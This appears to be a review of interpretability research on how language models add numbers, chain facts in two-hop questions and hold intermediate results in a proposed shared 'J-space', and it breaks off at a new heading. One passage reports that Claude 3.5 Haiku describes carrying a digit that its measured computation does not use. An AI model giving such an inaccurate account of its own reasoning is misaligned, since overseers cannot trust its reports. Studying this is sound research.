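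In GPT-J, attention mostly moves the numbers and the feed-forward layers do the adding, whereas in GPT-2-XL attention supplied the remainders. These findings seem to conflict but may be compatible, because a head at the last token can also read the state at that same token. It can therefore pick up a remainder that an earlier feed-forward layer computed and add it to the output. Kantamneni and Tegmark classify some GPT-J heads as writing out the helix for the sum. Zhou and colleagues measured what each layer adds to the scores, which does not show where the layer got its information. The models also differ, and only GPT-2-XL had extra training on sums.

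### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic built an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and looked at which features took part, rather than starting with a shape for numbers. To work out what a feature responds to, they recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. On a chart with one of the two numbers on each axis, a feature that responds to a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to last digits appears as a regular grid.

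The graph shows the model splitting the problem into parallel paths. Of the two clearest, one computes the answer's approximate size and the other computes its last digit.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | Near 36 and near 60 | Ends in 6 and ends in 9 |
| Combining them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
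| Result | Sum near 92 | Sum ends in 5 |

A third route, of intermediate precision, also contributes to the estimate of the sum's size. The labels are the researchers' summaries, and "near 92" covers a range of totals. That range is enough to identify the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is within 5 of 92. The estimate already includes the 1 that would be carried from the units to the tens, so the model never has to carry it.

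The researchers call the features in the middle row lookup-table features, since each one covers a single entry in an addition table. There is a mathematical reason for having them. A unit in a feed-forward layer adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If the two numbers arrive as separate contributions, its total for the sum a + b has the form

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + constant

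It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), because both sides contain the same terms. If a unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both values on the left are positive. At least one value on the right must then be positive, so the unit is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. This means no unit of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model can detect it in two steps, using some units that respond to particular pairs and later units that combine all the pairs with the same sum.

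Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations* separately examines how the two routes combine. It uses the J-lens to interpret the input and output weights of a feature that responds to sums ending in 95, without running any prompt. On the input side, the feature responds to numbers that end in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are near 95. On the output side, it promotes numbers ending in 95 and suppresses their competitors. The feature works like an "and" condition that requires both the last digit and the approximate size.

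To test the graph, the researchers set features in the real model to the negative of their normal values. Doing this to the "ends in 6" feature shut down the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" feature should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the two routes are separable than for any exact account of what a route does when it is damaged.

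The researchers also found the feature for 6 + 9 active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where one period began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that change, because the new year ends in 8, as the sum 9 + 9 does.

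After the model answered 95 to a plain question about the same sum, the researchers asked how it got the answer. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The attribution graph for the answer 95 showed the same routes as before, with no carrying. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its method of adding because that method led to correct predictions.

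The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. The researchers' failure to find a carry step is also weaker evidence than the routes they found and tested, because an attribution graph leaves out part of what the model does. Still, the size estimate did work that the model's explanation attributes to carrying, so the explanation does not accurately describe the computation. The model gave it after the answer, so the text could not have helped produce the 95, whereas steps written before an answer could.

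### One algorithm or many rules

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". On this view, individual neurons apply narrow rules, such as one for results in a certain range or with a certain remainder, and the rules that fit a given sum together favour the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark summarise this as the claim that models use heuristics rather than a definite algorithm. Their own study of similar models presents the Clock algorithm as the method the models use.

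For rules about remainders, the two accounts can describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron receives a wave with a period of 10 that peaks when the sum s ends in 5, and becomes active only above a threshold:

max(0, cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9)

When the sum is 15, 25 or 95, the cosine is 1 and the neuron is active. When the sum ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is 0.81 and the neuron stays off. Someone who records only when the neuron is active would find the rule "the sum ends in 5", even though its input depends on the sum's position on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit the inputs of individual neurons with helices, and some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to pairs of numbers in much the same way as those neurons.

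Waves explain a large part of what these models do with numbers, but a pure Clock algorithm seems too simple to explain all of it. Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as those from 950 to 959, which a few waves cannot describe. Even for simple sums, the helix reproduced only part of the real state's effect, and it did worse on other tasks. The patching tests used only sums that the model gets right, so they do not explain why GPT-J fails on about one sum in five.

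The studies also seem to disagree about when the model represents the answer. In GPT-J, the helix for a + b is largely complete by layer 18 of 27, whereas in Haiku almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. These findings may be compatible, because the helix is a collection of partial results. One circle encodes whether the sum is odd, another encodes its last digit, and the line encodes its approximate size. A model could hold all of these in the middle layers and have no feature for 95 in particular until it turns them into a score for that token.

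Whichever description is better, the layers do more than recall an answer. The model computes partial results, "ends in 5" and "near 92", before the answer, and changing the features that represent them changes what it writes. The definition of a reasoning step does not require a single procedure that covers every sum. The choice of description could matter for much longer numbers, because a set of narrow rules might extend to them less well than a general algorithm would. All of these experiments used numbers short enough to fit in one token.

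### Several operations in one pass

The routes in 36 + 59 run in parallel, so the sum gives little idea of how many operations a model can do in sequence. A slightly better example is how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. According to *a geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in a single forward pass. The 14 appears in neither the question nor the answer. Given the importance of circles, one might have expected the model to use a more direct method, placing the months on a circle of twelve and moving halfway round. Goodfire sees the model's method as an efficient reuse of the circuits it already has for addition.

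A model has to use an intermediate result without writing it as the answer. The Anthropic researchers studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model correctly completes with 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 raised the score of "9" as the answer, but features that recognised the form of the expression directed the 9 into the multiplication.

A longer example comes from Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives it the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answers 49. The calculation has three operations, and each needs the result of the one before it:

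4 + 17 = 21

21 × 2 = 42

42 + 7 = 49

The researchers read the last token with the J-lens and tracked the rank of all three results through the layers, which they numbered as percentages of the model's depth. None of the three appeared in the first third of the model. They then rose in rank together until about layer 71, when the 21 reached first place. The 42 reached it about eight layers later, and the 49 only in the final layers.

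We would expect that order if the model worked through the steps. To check whether it used the results, the researchers changed each one and looked for the depth at which the change had an effect. To change the 21 to another number, they averaged the model's states over many prompts where the first result was the new number, then subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21. They added this difference to the state at a single layer. If the new number were 30, for example, the answer should become 30 × 2 + 7 = 67.

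When the researchers replaced the 21 around layer 71, the answer changed to fit. Replacing it much earlier or later had no effect, presumably because the model had not yet computed the 21 or had already used it to get 42. Replacing the 42 worked around layer 79, and replacing the 49 worked only in the last few layers. The patches did not depend on the J-lens, but they gave the same order at nearly the same depths as the J-lens did. In this example, 21 and 42 meet all the conditions for hidden reasoning steps. This is enough to refute the exclusivity claim if it covers every calculation a model makes.

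The researchers examined the same expression in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by building an attribution graph from J-lens directions. The graph shows 21, 42 and 49 in the same order. The 42 receives input from the 21 and, less expectedly, from a concept that the lens decodes as "doubled". The model seems to have merged "multiply" and "2" into a single doubling operation before applying it. To test the graph, the researchers swapped one concept for another throughout the upper half of the layers.

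| Swap in Sonnet 4.5 | Answer that should follow | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 7 becomes another number | 42 plus that number | More likely, but 49 stays on top |
| 4 or 17 becomes another number | Depends on the new sum | Almost none |

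The first two swaps are the most informative. Both insert 63, but depending on which result it replaces, the model either doubles it and adds 7 or only adds 7. If the inserted number simply pushed the output towards some number associated with 63, the two swaps should have had the same effect.

The failed swaps were in the first addition, 17 + 4, where changing either number through the J-lens leaves the final answer at 49. The graph shows the sum, 21, but little of the computation that produced it, with some input from 17 and none from 4. The researchers conclude that this addition happens outside the J-space, the part of the model's activity that the lens can express as a small set of words. They also call the graph a partial account, because most of the influence on the output passes through parts that the lens doesn't label.

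The J-lens also had trouble with numbers in another experiment, where the researchers swapped one item for another in short factual prompts and checked whether the answer changed to match. At normal strength, this worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with small numbers. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the representation it calculates with doesn't match the direction the lens assigns to that number's token. The helix makes the second explanation plausible, because numbers in the smaller models share a few circles and a line, while the J-lens gives every number token its own direction. A failed swap is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't calculating with that number.

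## How layers combine facts to answer two-step questions

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to retrieve two facts from its weights, whereas the prompt for a sum such as 36 + 59 contains both numbers. The model first has to identify the animal as a spider, and only then can it look up how many legs a spider has.

Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they often call the intermediate result, "spider", the bridge entity because it links the two facts. Language models answer some two-hop questions easily and fail on others even when they know both facts. How a model recalls a single fact helps explain why.

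### How a model recalls one fact

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains recall with the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Neither name identifies the player alone, so the model must first combine them. At the token "Jordan", attention in an early layer adds the information that the previous token was "Michael". The residual stream at that position then contains a signal for each name, and the feed-forward layers use the two signals together as a lookup key.

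A feed-forward unit can recognise the pair because it becomes active only above a threshold. Suppose each signal has a strength of 1 when the name is present and 0 when it is absent, and the unit computes

max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1.5)

For "Michael Jordan", the result is 0.5. For "Michael Jackson", the sum is negative, so the unit stays at 0. When the unit is active, its output weights add "basketball" to the stream. A real model probably spreads this work over many units, but the principle is the same. The input weights detect a subject, and the output weights add something the model has learned about it.

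The lookup also retrieves "Chicago" and other facts, because the words that determine which fact is relevant come later. Some of these facts may become useful only several sentences later. The request is complete by the token "of", and attention in later layers copies the sport from the "Jordan" position. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a similar account from Geva and colleagues (2023), in which feed-forward layers recall facts and deeper attention layers extract the relevant one.

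### When the second lookup comes too late

A two-hop question needs a second lookup that starts from the result of the first. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. It finds Lennon at the token "Imagine", much as it finds basketball at "Jordan". But once a layer has produced that result, only higher layers can use it. If the model stores the fact about Lennon's wife only in lower layers, it can identify Lennon correctly and still be unable to look up his wife.

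Earlier studies, including one by Sohee Yang and others in 2024, found signs of hidden two-step reasoning in large models. The signs were stronger for the first step than for the second, and larger models did better only on the first. Biran and colleagues point out that these studies didn't trace how information moved through the layers and token positions.

"Hopping Too Late" tested six open models, with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 82,020 two-step questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It used a method called Patchscopes to read the models' internal states. Researchers copy the vector from one layer and position, then paste it over a placeholder at the end of a second prompt. That prompt contains short descriptions of things such as Syria and Samsung, so the model continues by describing whatever the pasted vector represents. If the vector from the song title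 "Imagine" produces a description of John Lennon, the model had already identified him by that layer.

When the models answered correctly, the intermediate result became readable before the answer did. For four of the six models, the table shows the average layer at which the intermediate result and the answer first appeared.

| Model | Total layers | Intermediate result, at "Imagine" | Answer, at the last token |
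|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |

Using Patchscopes, the researchers found the intermediate result at "Imagine" in only 46 to 75 per cent of the correctly answered questions, depending on the model, so the averages leave out many cases. They therefore also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last token, seven layers at a time, to find the layers where the answer depended on it. With this test and two ways of reading the last token, they detected important information passing between the two positions, mostly in the middle layers, for 78 to 97 per cent of the correct answers.

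The researchers then studied two-step questions that a model got wrong even though it answered both single-fact questions correctly. If the model had identified Lennon in too late a layer, a second run through the earlier layers should help. The researchers took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the forward pass continue. This technique, called back-patching, fixed between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

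These figures are generous, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs. The researchers therefore treat back-patching as a test of their explanation, not as a practical way to improve a model. The timing evidence is mixed, because the intermediate result appeared later in the failures than in the successes in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. Late lookups probably explain only some of the failures.

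### Facts learned separately

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a failure that became known as the two-hop curse. Researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that required two facts. The models could not have seen the answers in their original training. They failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. Models trained this way do well on the same kind of question if they can write out the intermediate fact. A shortage of layers can't easily explain the failure, because the model has the same number of layers in every case. The difference must have something to do with how it learned the facts.

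Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation from a much smaller system in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up entities and relations. The model learned every individual fact, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. We call those facts practised and the rest isolated. They then tested the model on two-hop questions it had never seen.

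| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Eventually perfect |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves later in training |
| Practised | Isolated | Fails throughout |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails throughout |

Only the second fact has to be one the model has practised. The model finds the intermediate result by layer 5, and the layers above have to look up the second fact. When the researchers replaced the vector for an intermediate result with one the model had formed from a different fact about the same entity, the trained model still usually gave the right answer. By late in training, this worked even if the replacement came from an isolated fact, so the first lookup was producing a result that the upper layers could use.

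The upper layers fail because they never had to learn the isolated facts. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that one linear map could predict the final vector from the layer-5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. If the second step of a two-hop question uses an isolated fact, the model has to retrieve it in the upper layers, which don't contain it.

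To check this, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, giving them the hidden vectors for an entity and a relation in place of the tokens. They added no two-hop questions, yet the model became much better at the kinds of question it had failed. Running the same layers twice also solved the problem.

The same explanation may account for the two-hop curse. Fine-tuning on an invented fact may teach only the lower layers to retrieve it. A well-known real fact probably appears in many training texts where the model needs it partway through a calculation, which would train the upper layers to retrieve it too. If this is right, an invented fact should be easier to use as the first step than as the second. But GPT-4o is very different from a small symbolic model, so the explanation may not apply to it, and the fine-tuned models may have failed for other reasons.

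### When both facts are in the prompt

A model can fail at a two-step question even when the prompt contains all the facts it needs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts that give the birth years of three people, then match each of three more people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model has to say when one of the second group was born. If Anna was born in 1987 and David was born in the same year as Anna, the model has to follow the link from David to Anna and then find her birth year.

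The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and guessing among the three years would give 33.3 per cent accuracy. The study trained transformers and several other architectures from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Among the models trained on a trillion tokens, all but the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five percentage points of guessing. Those transformers reached about 50 per cent, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the facts. With no unrelated text, every model scored at least 99 per cent on an easier version that asked only for a birth year stated in the prompt.

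This result reflects how the models were trained more than what layers can do. In earlier experiments by the same research group, a much smaller transformer quickly learned to follow several links almost perfectly when it saw many examples during training. It had an extra component for mixing information from neighbouring tokens, but adding that component to the larger models did not fix their failure on the birth-year question. The larger models had trained on ordinary web text, which may contain few clear examples of the skill. They had also seen far less text than commercial models. For this reason, *Physics of Language Models* recommends adding simple multi-step questions early in training.

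### How often models now succeed

Liu and colleagues measured how success changes with the number of steps, using MQuAKE, a collection of questions that require two, three or four facts. They separated failures to combine facts from failures to know them, and the table includes only questions for which the model answered correctly when asked about each fact separately. The percentages are calculated from their counts.

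| Facts to combine | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 44% (233 of 531) | 59% (609 of 1,029) |
| Three | 27% (133 of 499) | 41% (330 of 807) |
| Four | 19% (42 of 220) | 41% (275 of 672) |

Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, does better than the older GPT-J at every length, but still fails on two in five two-hop questions whose facts it knows. Larger and newer models can do much better. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answers nearly all of 50 two-hop questions without writing any steps.

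The two sets of questions differ, so the results don't measure how much models have improved. Anthropic's researchers chose prompts with known intermediate results to study how the model reasons, and some, like the one about the spider, use very familiar facts. Sonnet 4.5 might have learned some of the answers directly. But if it really combines the facts, the general claim that language models can't combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step no longer holds.

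### Answers that don't need the intermediate fact

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly by taking a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to find the year, 1984, and then recall that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, and her name must appear near "United States" in many training texts, so a model could use that association without finding the year. It could also guess "United States" because it is a common answer.

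Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Biran and colleagues instead removed part of each question and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They dropped the question about *Imagine* for any model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or to "The spouse of the performer is". This filter works without access to the training data, but it can miss a model that has memorised the complete sentence with its answer.

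A model can't have memorised facts that researchers have just invented, but it also hasn't seen them in as many different contexts as real facts. Its failures on invented facts may therefore be weak evidence of how well it combines facts it learned in the ordinary way.

Shortcuts may matter more for longer questions. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to find where results first become readable in Llama 3 8B. For two-hop questions, the intermediate result came first, as expected, at layer 4.6 on average at the subject's position. The answer followed at layer 10.1, at the last token. For questions that needed four facts, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before even the first intermediate result, at layer 5.6. The researchers call this layer-order inversion, and it could not happen if the model worked through the facts strictly in sequence.

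They propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including some from the end of the chain, which can favour the right answer much as an intuition might. When they disrupted the model's internal states at different layers and positions, the results suggested that early recall affects the answer, especially in weaker models and on longer questions. This could also help explain why Llama 3 8B does as well with four facts as with three. If the model answered every question by chaining facts one at a time, an extra fact should make errors more likely.

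The order alone doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. Patchscopes readings from early layers are noisy, though the researchers found the same four-fact inversion after filtering them. A trace of the answer can also appear early while a slower chain of lookups determines the final choice. But a correct answer to a four-step question is weak evidence that the model took four steps. Liu and colleagues also cite Yao and others (2024), who removed the first fact from models and found that the models could still answer some questions that seemed to depend on it.

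### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can test whether a model chains lookups or uses a shortcut by changing the intermediate fact inside the model. If the model has stored only a direct association between the question and the answer, the change should not affect its answer.

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activated features that made the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features raised the probability of "Austin".

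The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. This shortcut and the two-step route were both active in the same forward pass, so a correct answer alone could not have shown which one mattered. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still said "Dallas". No association between Dallas and Austin could produce that answer, so the model must have been able to use the state to find the capital.

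### Swapping a spider for an ant

With the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's researchers could repeat this kind of test without building a graph for each prompt. Replacing "spider" with "ant" had changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, but that might have been a lucky example, so they tried the same kind of swap on their 50 two-hop prompts. For each prompt, they replaced the real intermediate result with a random one from the same category, and counted a success only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice.

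| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

This standard is demanding because a swap that merely damaged the model might change the answer, but would rarely produce the one that matched a randomly chosen replacement. A memorised link from "spins webs" and "legs" to 8 wouldn't produce a 6 either. So on most of these prompts, all three models can use the intermediate result to find the second fact.

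The success rates measure how often this method can redirect a model, and the share of questions answered in two steps could be higher. The 30 and 46 per cent of swaps that failed are not necessarily cases where the model took only a shortcut. An imperfect J-lens direction may leave part of the original concept behind. The model may also have a second copy of the concept elsewhere, or use both a chain and a shortcut, as in the Dallas example.

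Another experiment tested how much the model depends on such representations. Across a range of layers, the researchers removed each token's ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed, so the removal had not simply broken the model. This fits the idea that two-hop questions need an intermediate result that many single-fact questions do not.

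### Whether "spider" already contains "8"

The swaps would be much weaker evidence if the direction for "spider" already contained part of the answer. To check for this, the researchers compared the depths at which two kinds of swap take effect.

At a layer where the model has found "spider" but hasn't yet computed 8, swapping "8" for "6" should have little lasting effect, because later layers will still use "spider" to compute 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" should change the answer to 6, because later layers will use "ant" instead. Nearer the output, the model has already used "spider", so only swapping the 8 changes the answer.

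The median gap between the two swaps, about 17 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's depth, is therefore hard to explain if the spider swap only changes the answer directly. However, the comparison covers only successful swaps, and the gap may be small or absent for some prompts.

In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate result worked considerably better than swapping the answer. This also counts against the idea that the model answers the champagne question from a general "Frenchness" without finding France. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that "France" and "Paris" would then both be tied to the same associations, so swapping either should work about equally well.

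The researchers also tried another way of representing intermediate results such as China. They averaged the model's states over prompts that hinted at the country through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate results. Because the questions had different answers, no single answer such as "Beijing" should dominate what remained. Swapping the J-space part of these representations produced the matching answer on 61 per cent of 90 two-hop prompts.

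The averaging makes it less likely that the swaps depend on the answer to one particular question, but it can't rule out general associations with a country, which would remain after averaging. The best evidence against those associations is still the difference in depth, which does not hold for every question. On the prompts where the two swaps were about equally effective in Qwen 3.6 27B, the model may have reached the answer through general associations without identifying the intermediate fact.

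## Whether hidden steps share a common working memory

Researchers could use the J-lens to read and replace "spider", "France" and 21, which are intermediate results in very different tasks. To explain this, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposed in July 2026 that models keep many intermediate results in a shared format, a small set of word-like representations in the middle layers, and that later layers can use these representations for whatever the prompt requires.

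In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that models have reason to develop such a format. Many names should lead a model to "basketball", and the model can use that result in many ways, such as naming a sport or predicting a stadium later in a news article. With one shared direction for basketball, any part of the model that produces the concept can pass it to any part that needs it. Sharing has no such benefit if only one part produces a result and only one other part uses it, so some results may stay in a private format. Nanda calls the shared store a working memory.

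### What the J-space contains

The researchers approximate this working memory with the J-space. A model has more tokens, and so more J-lens vectors, than its residual stream has dimensions. A large enough mixture of these vectors could therefore reproduce any activation. To avoid this, the J-space includes only mixtures of a few vectors in positive amounts:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

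Each v is the J-lens vector of a different token, and k is usually 25 or less. A search procedure looks for the mixture closest to an activation h, which splits h into two parts:

h = h_J + h_rest

In the sentence about the animal that spins webs, h_J might contain a large amount of "spider" and smaller amounts of "legs" and "eight". Everything else the model represents at that position is in h_rest.

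To estimate how many vectors are active at once, the researchers added them until the next one improved the match to the activations no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median was about 25 vectors. These explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions did. By this measure, most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

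Twenty-five active vectors can stand for far fewer than 25 ideas. *Verbalizable Representations* tested this with lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far ranked in the J-lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared once the model had read the first few, including animals that came later in the list. The model was probably representing the category "animals" with many vectors. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals quickly disappeared.

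### The middle layers

The J-space has readable contents only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers. Within this band, the same word often stays at the top of the readout over several neighbouring tokens, which is consistent with the model holding a concept in memory as it reads.

These measurements all rely on the J-lens, so the early layers might contain results that it cannot read. The researchers therefore looked for a change at the same depth without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

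(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from country B towards country A as α increased. From about 38 per cent of the depth onward, it stayed close to country B and then switched abruptly to country A. The model seems to settle on an interpretation at roughly the depth where the J-space becomes readable.

This makes the boundary more credible, but it doesn't rule out intermediate results in earlier layers. In four open models, Biran and colleagues could decode the performer of *Imagine* at average depths of 14 to 34 per cent. They used different models and a different reading method, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, some hidden steps may happen before the J-lens can detect them.

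### One format for many uses

If the J-space is a shared format, the same representation should work in many tasks. The researchers made the same swap, replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China", in prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent. The model gave the right answer for China each time. They then tried swaps in 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and small numbers. The model's top answer fit the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Most of the successes were country swaps and none involved numbers, so the evidence for a shared format is much stronger for some concepts than for others.

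The model's weights provide separate evidence. According to *Verbalizable Representations*, feed-forward layers in the middle of the model amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but barely amplify the outputs of individual units in the layer before. A small group of attention heads, about 1 per cent of those in the middle layers, also copies J-space contents from one token position to another. Switching off these heads left 67 per cent of the top 25 J-lens words in place at the most affected layers, while switching off the same number of other heads left 86 per cent.

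### Testing the J-space against everything else

A successful J-lens swap doesn't show that the J-space is special, because swapping the rest of the activation might work just as well. To compare the two, the researchers used the averaged representations of intermediate results from the previous section, which they had built without the J-lens. They split each one into a J-space part, with roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately in 90 two-hop prompts.

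| What they swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

The last row reports a test of whether the remainder acts through the J-space. If researchers replace "China" with "France" in the remainder, a later layer might detect France there and add it to the J-space. Holding the J-space part at its original values blocks this route, and most of the remaining effect disappears.

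In these swaps, one part of the activation implies China while the other implies France, and the answer usually follows the J-space part, even though that part accounts for little of the variance. This is the best evidence that the J-space does more than reflect results the model uses elsewhere. However, holding the J-space fixed also keeps "China" active in it, which favours the original answer, so the 6 per cent figure doesn't show that the remainder would be useless if the two parts agreed.

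*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a related effect in models that process both images and text, using a different lens. In 40 cases, a model had to identify a country from its flag, find the capital, and answer a question about that city. Changing the representation of the country could redirect the final answer, and changing that of the capital as well gave better control over the answer.

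### Removing the J-space from fourteen tasks

The researchers tested which abilities depend on the J-space by removing its most active directions, as they had for the two-hop questions, while Sonnet 4.5 worked on fourteen tasks. For comparison, they also ran the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed.

| Almost unaffected | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions with no options given |
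| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising a text |
| Classifying sentiment | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing a sonnet |
| Choosing the odd one out | Completing an analogy |
| | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| | Two-hop questions |

The tasks on the left mostly involve recognising or selecting something, while those on the right require the model to produce content that the prompt doesn't supply directly. Many of the trivia questions on the right need only a single fact, so the J-space seems to matter for more than multi-step reasoning.

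In the other two tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset, either writing out its reasoning or answering directly. Removing the J-space did substantially less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers suggest that once the model writes down a result, it no longer has to hold it internally. A model that answers (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly has to keep 21 and 42 in its layers, but one that writes "4 + 17 = 21" can read the 21 from the text.

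The design of the experiment may explain part of this difference. The researchers left alone any word the model was about to write, so they would leave "21" in place as the model wrote it but could remove it when the model needed the number without writing it. Writing also gives the model more forward passes and more chances to correct a mistake. The contrast suggests that text can partly replace a hidden working memory, but it doesn't show how many steps a model can take without text.

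### What bypasses the J-space

Some tasks do not rely on the J-space copy of the information they use. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed which author Sonnet 4.5 named, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. *Verbalizable Representations* reports the same pattern across eight passages in different languages. The swap also had little effect on anomaly detection. When a French sentence was inserted into a Spanish passage, the model still detected the change of language, even though the J-space now represented the surrounding text as French.

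In another task, the relevant information appeared in the J-space only when the question required it. To continue a text with lines of roughly equal length, a model needs some measure of how many characters the current line contains. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages. In one with a line length of 46, they replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

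| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks in the same place |
| Give the number of characters | Yes | Answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, at more positions | Answer changes from F to S |

The researchers call tasks like the first "automatic" and tasks like the other two "flexible". On their account, a model needs the J-space when it has to pass a result to whichever operation the prompt specifies, but it can use a dedicated route for a well-practised task.

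This distinction is hard to apply to new tasks because the researchers can't reliably predict which ones will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass it would be true by definition. The theory can't make a strong prediction without an independent way to classify tasks.

### Hidden computation without words

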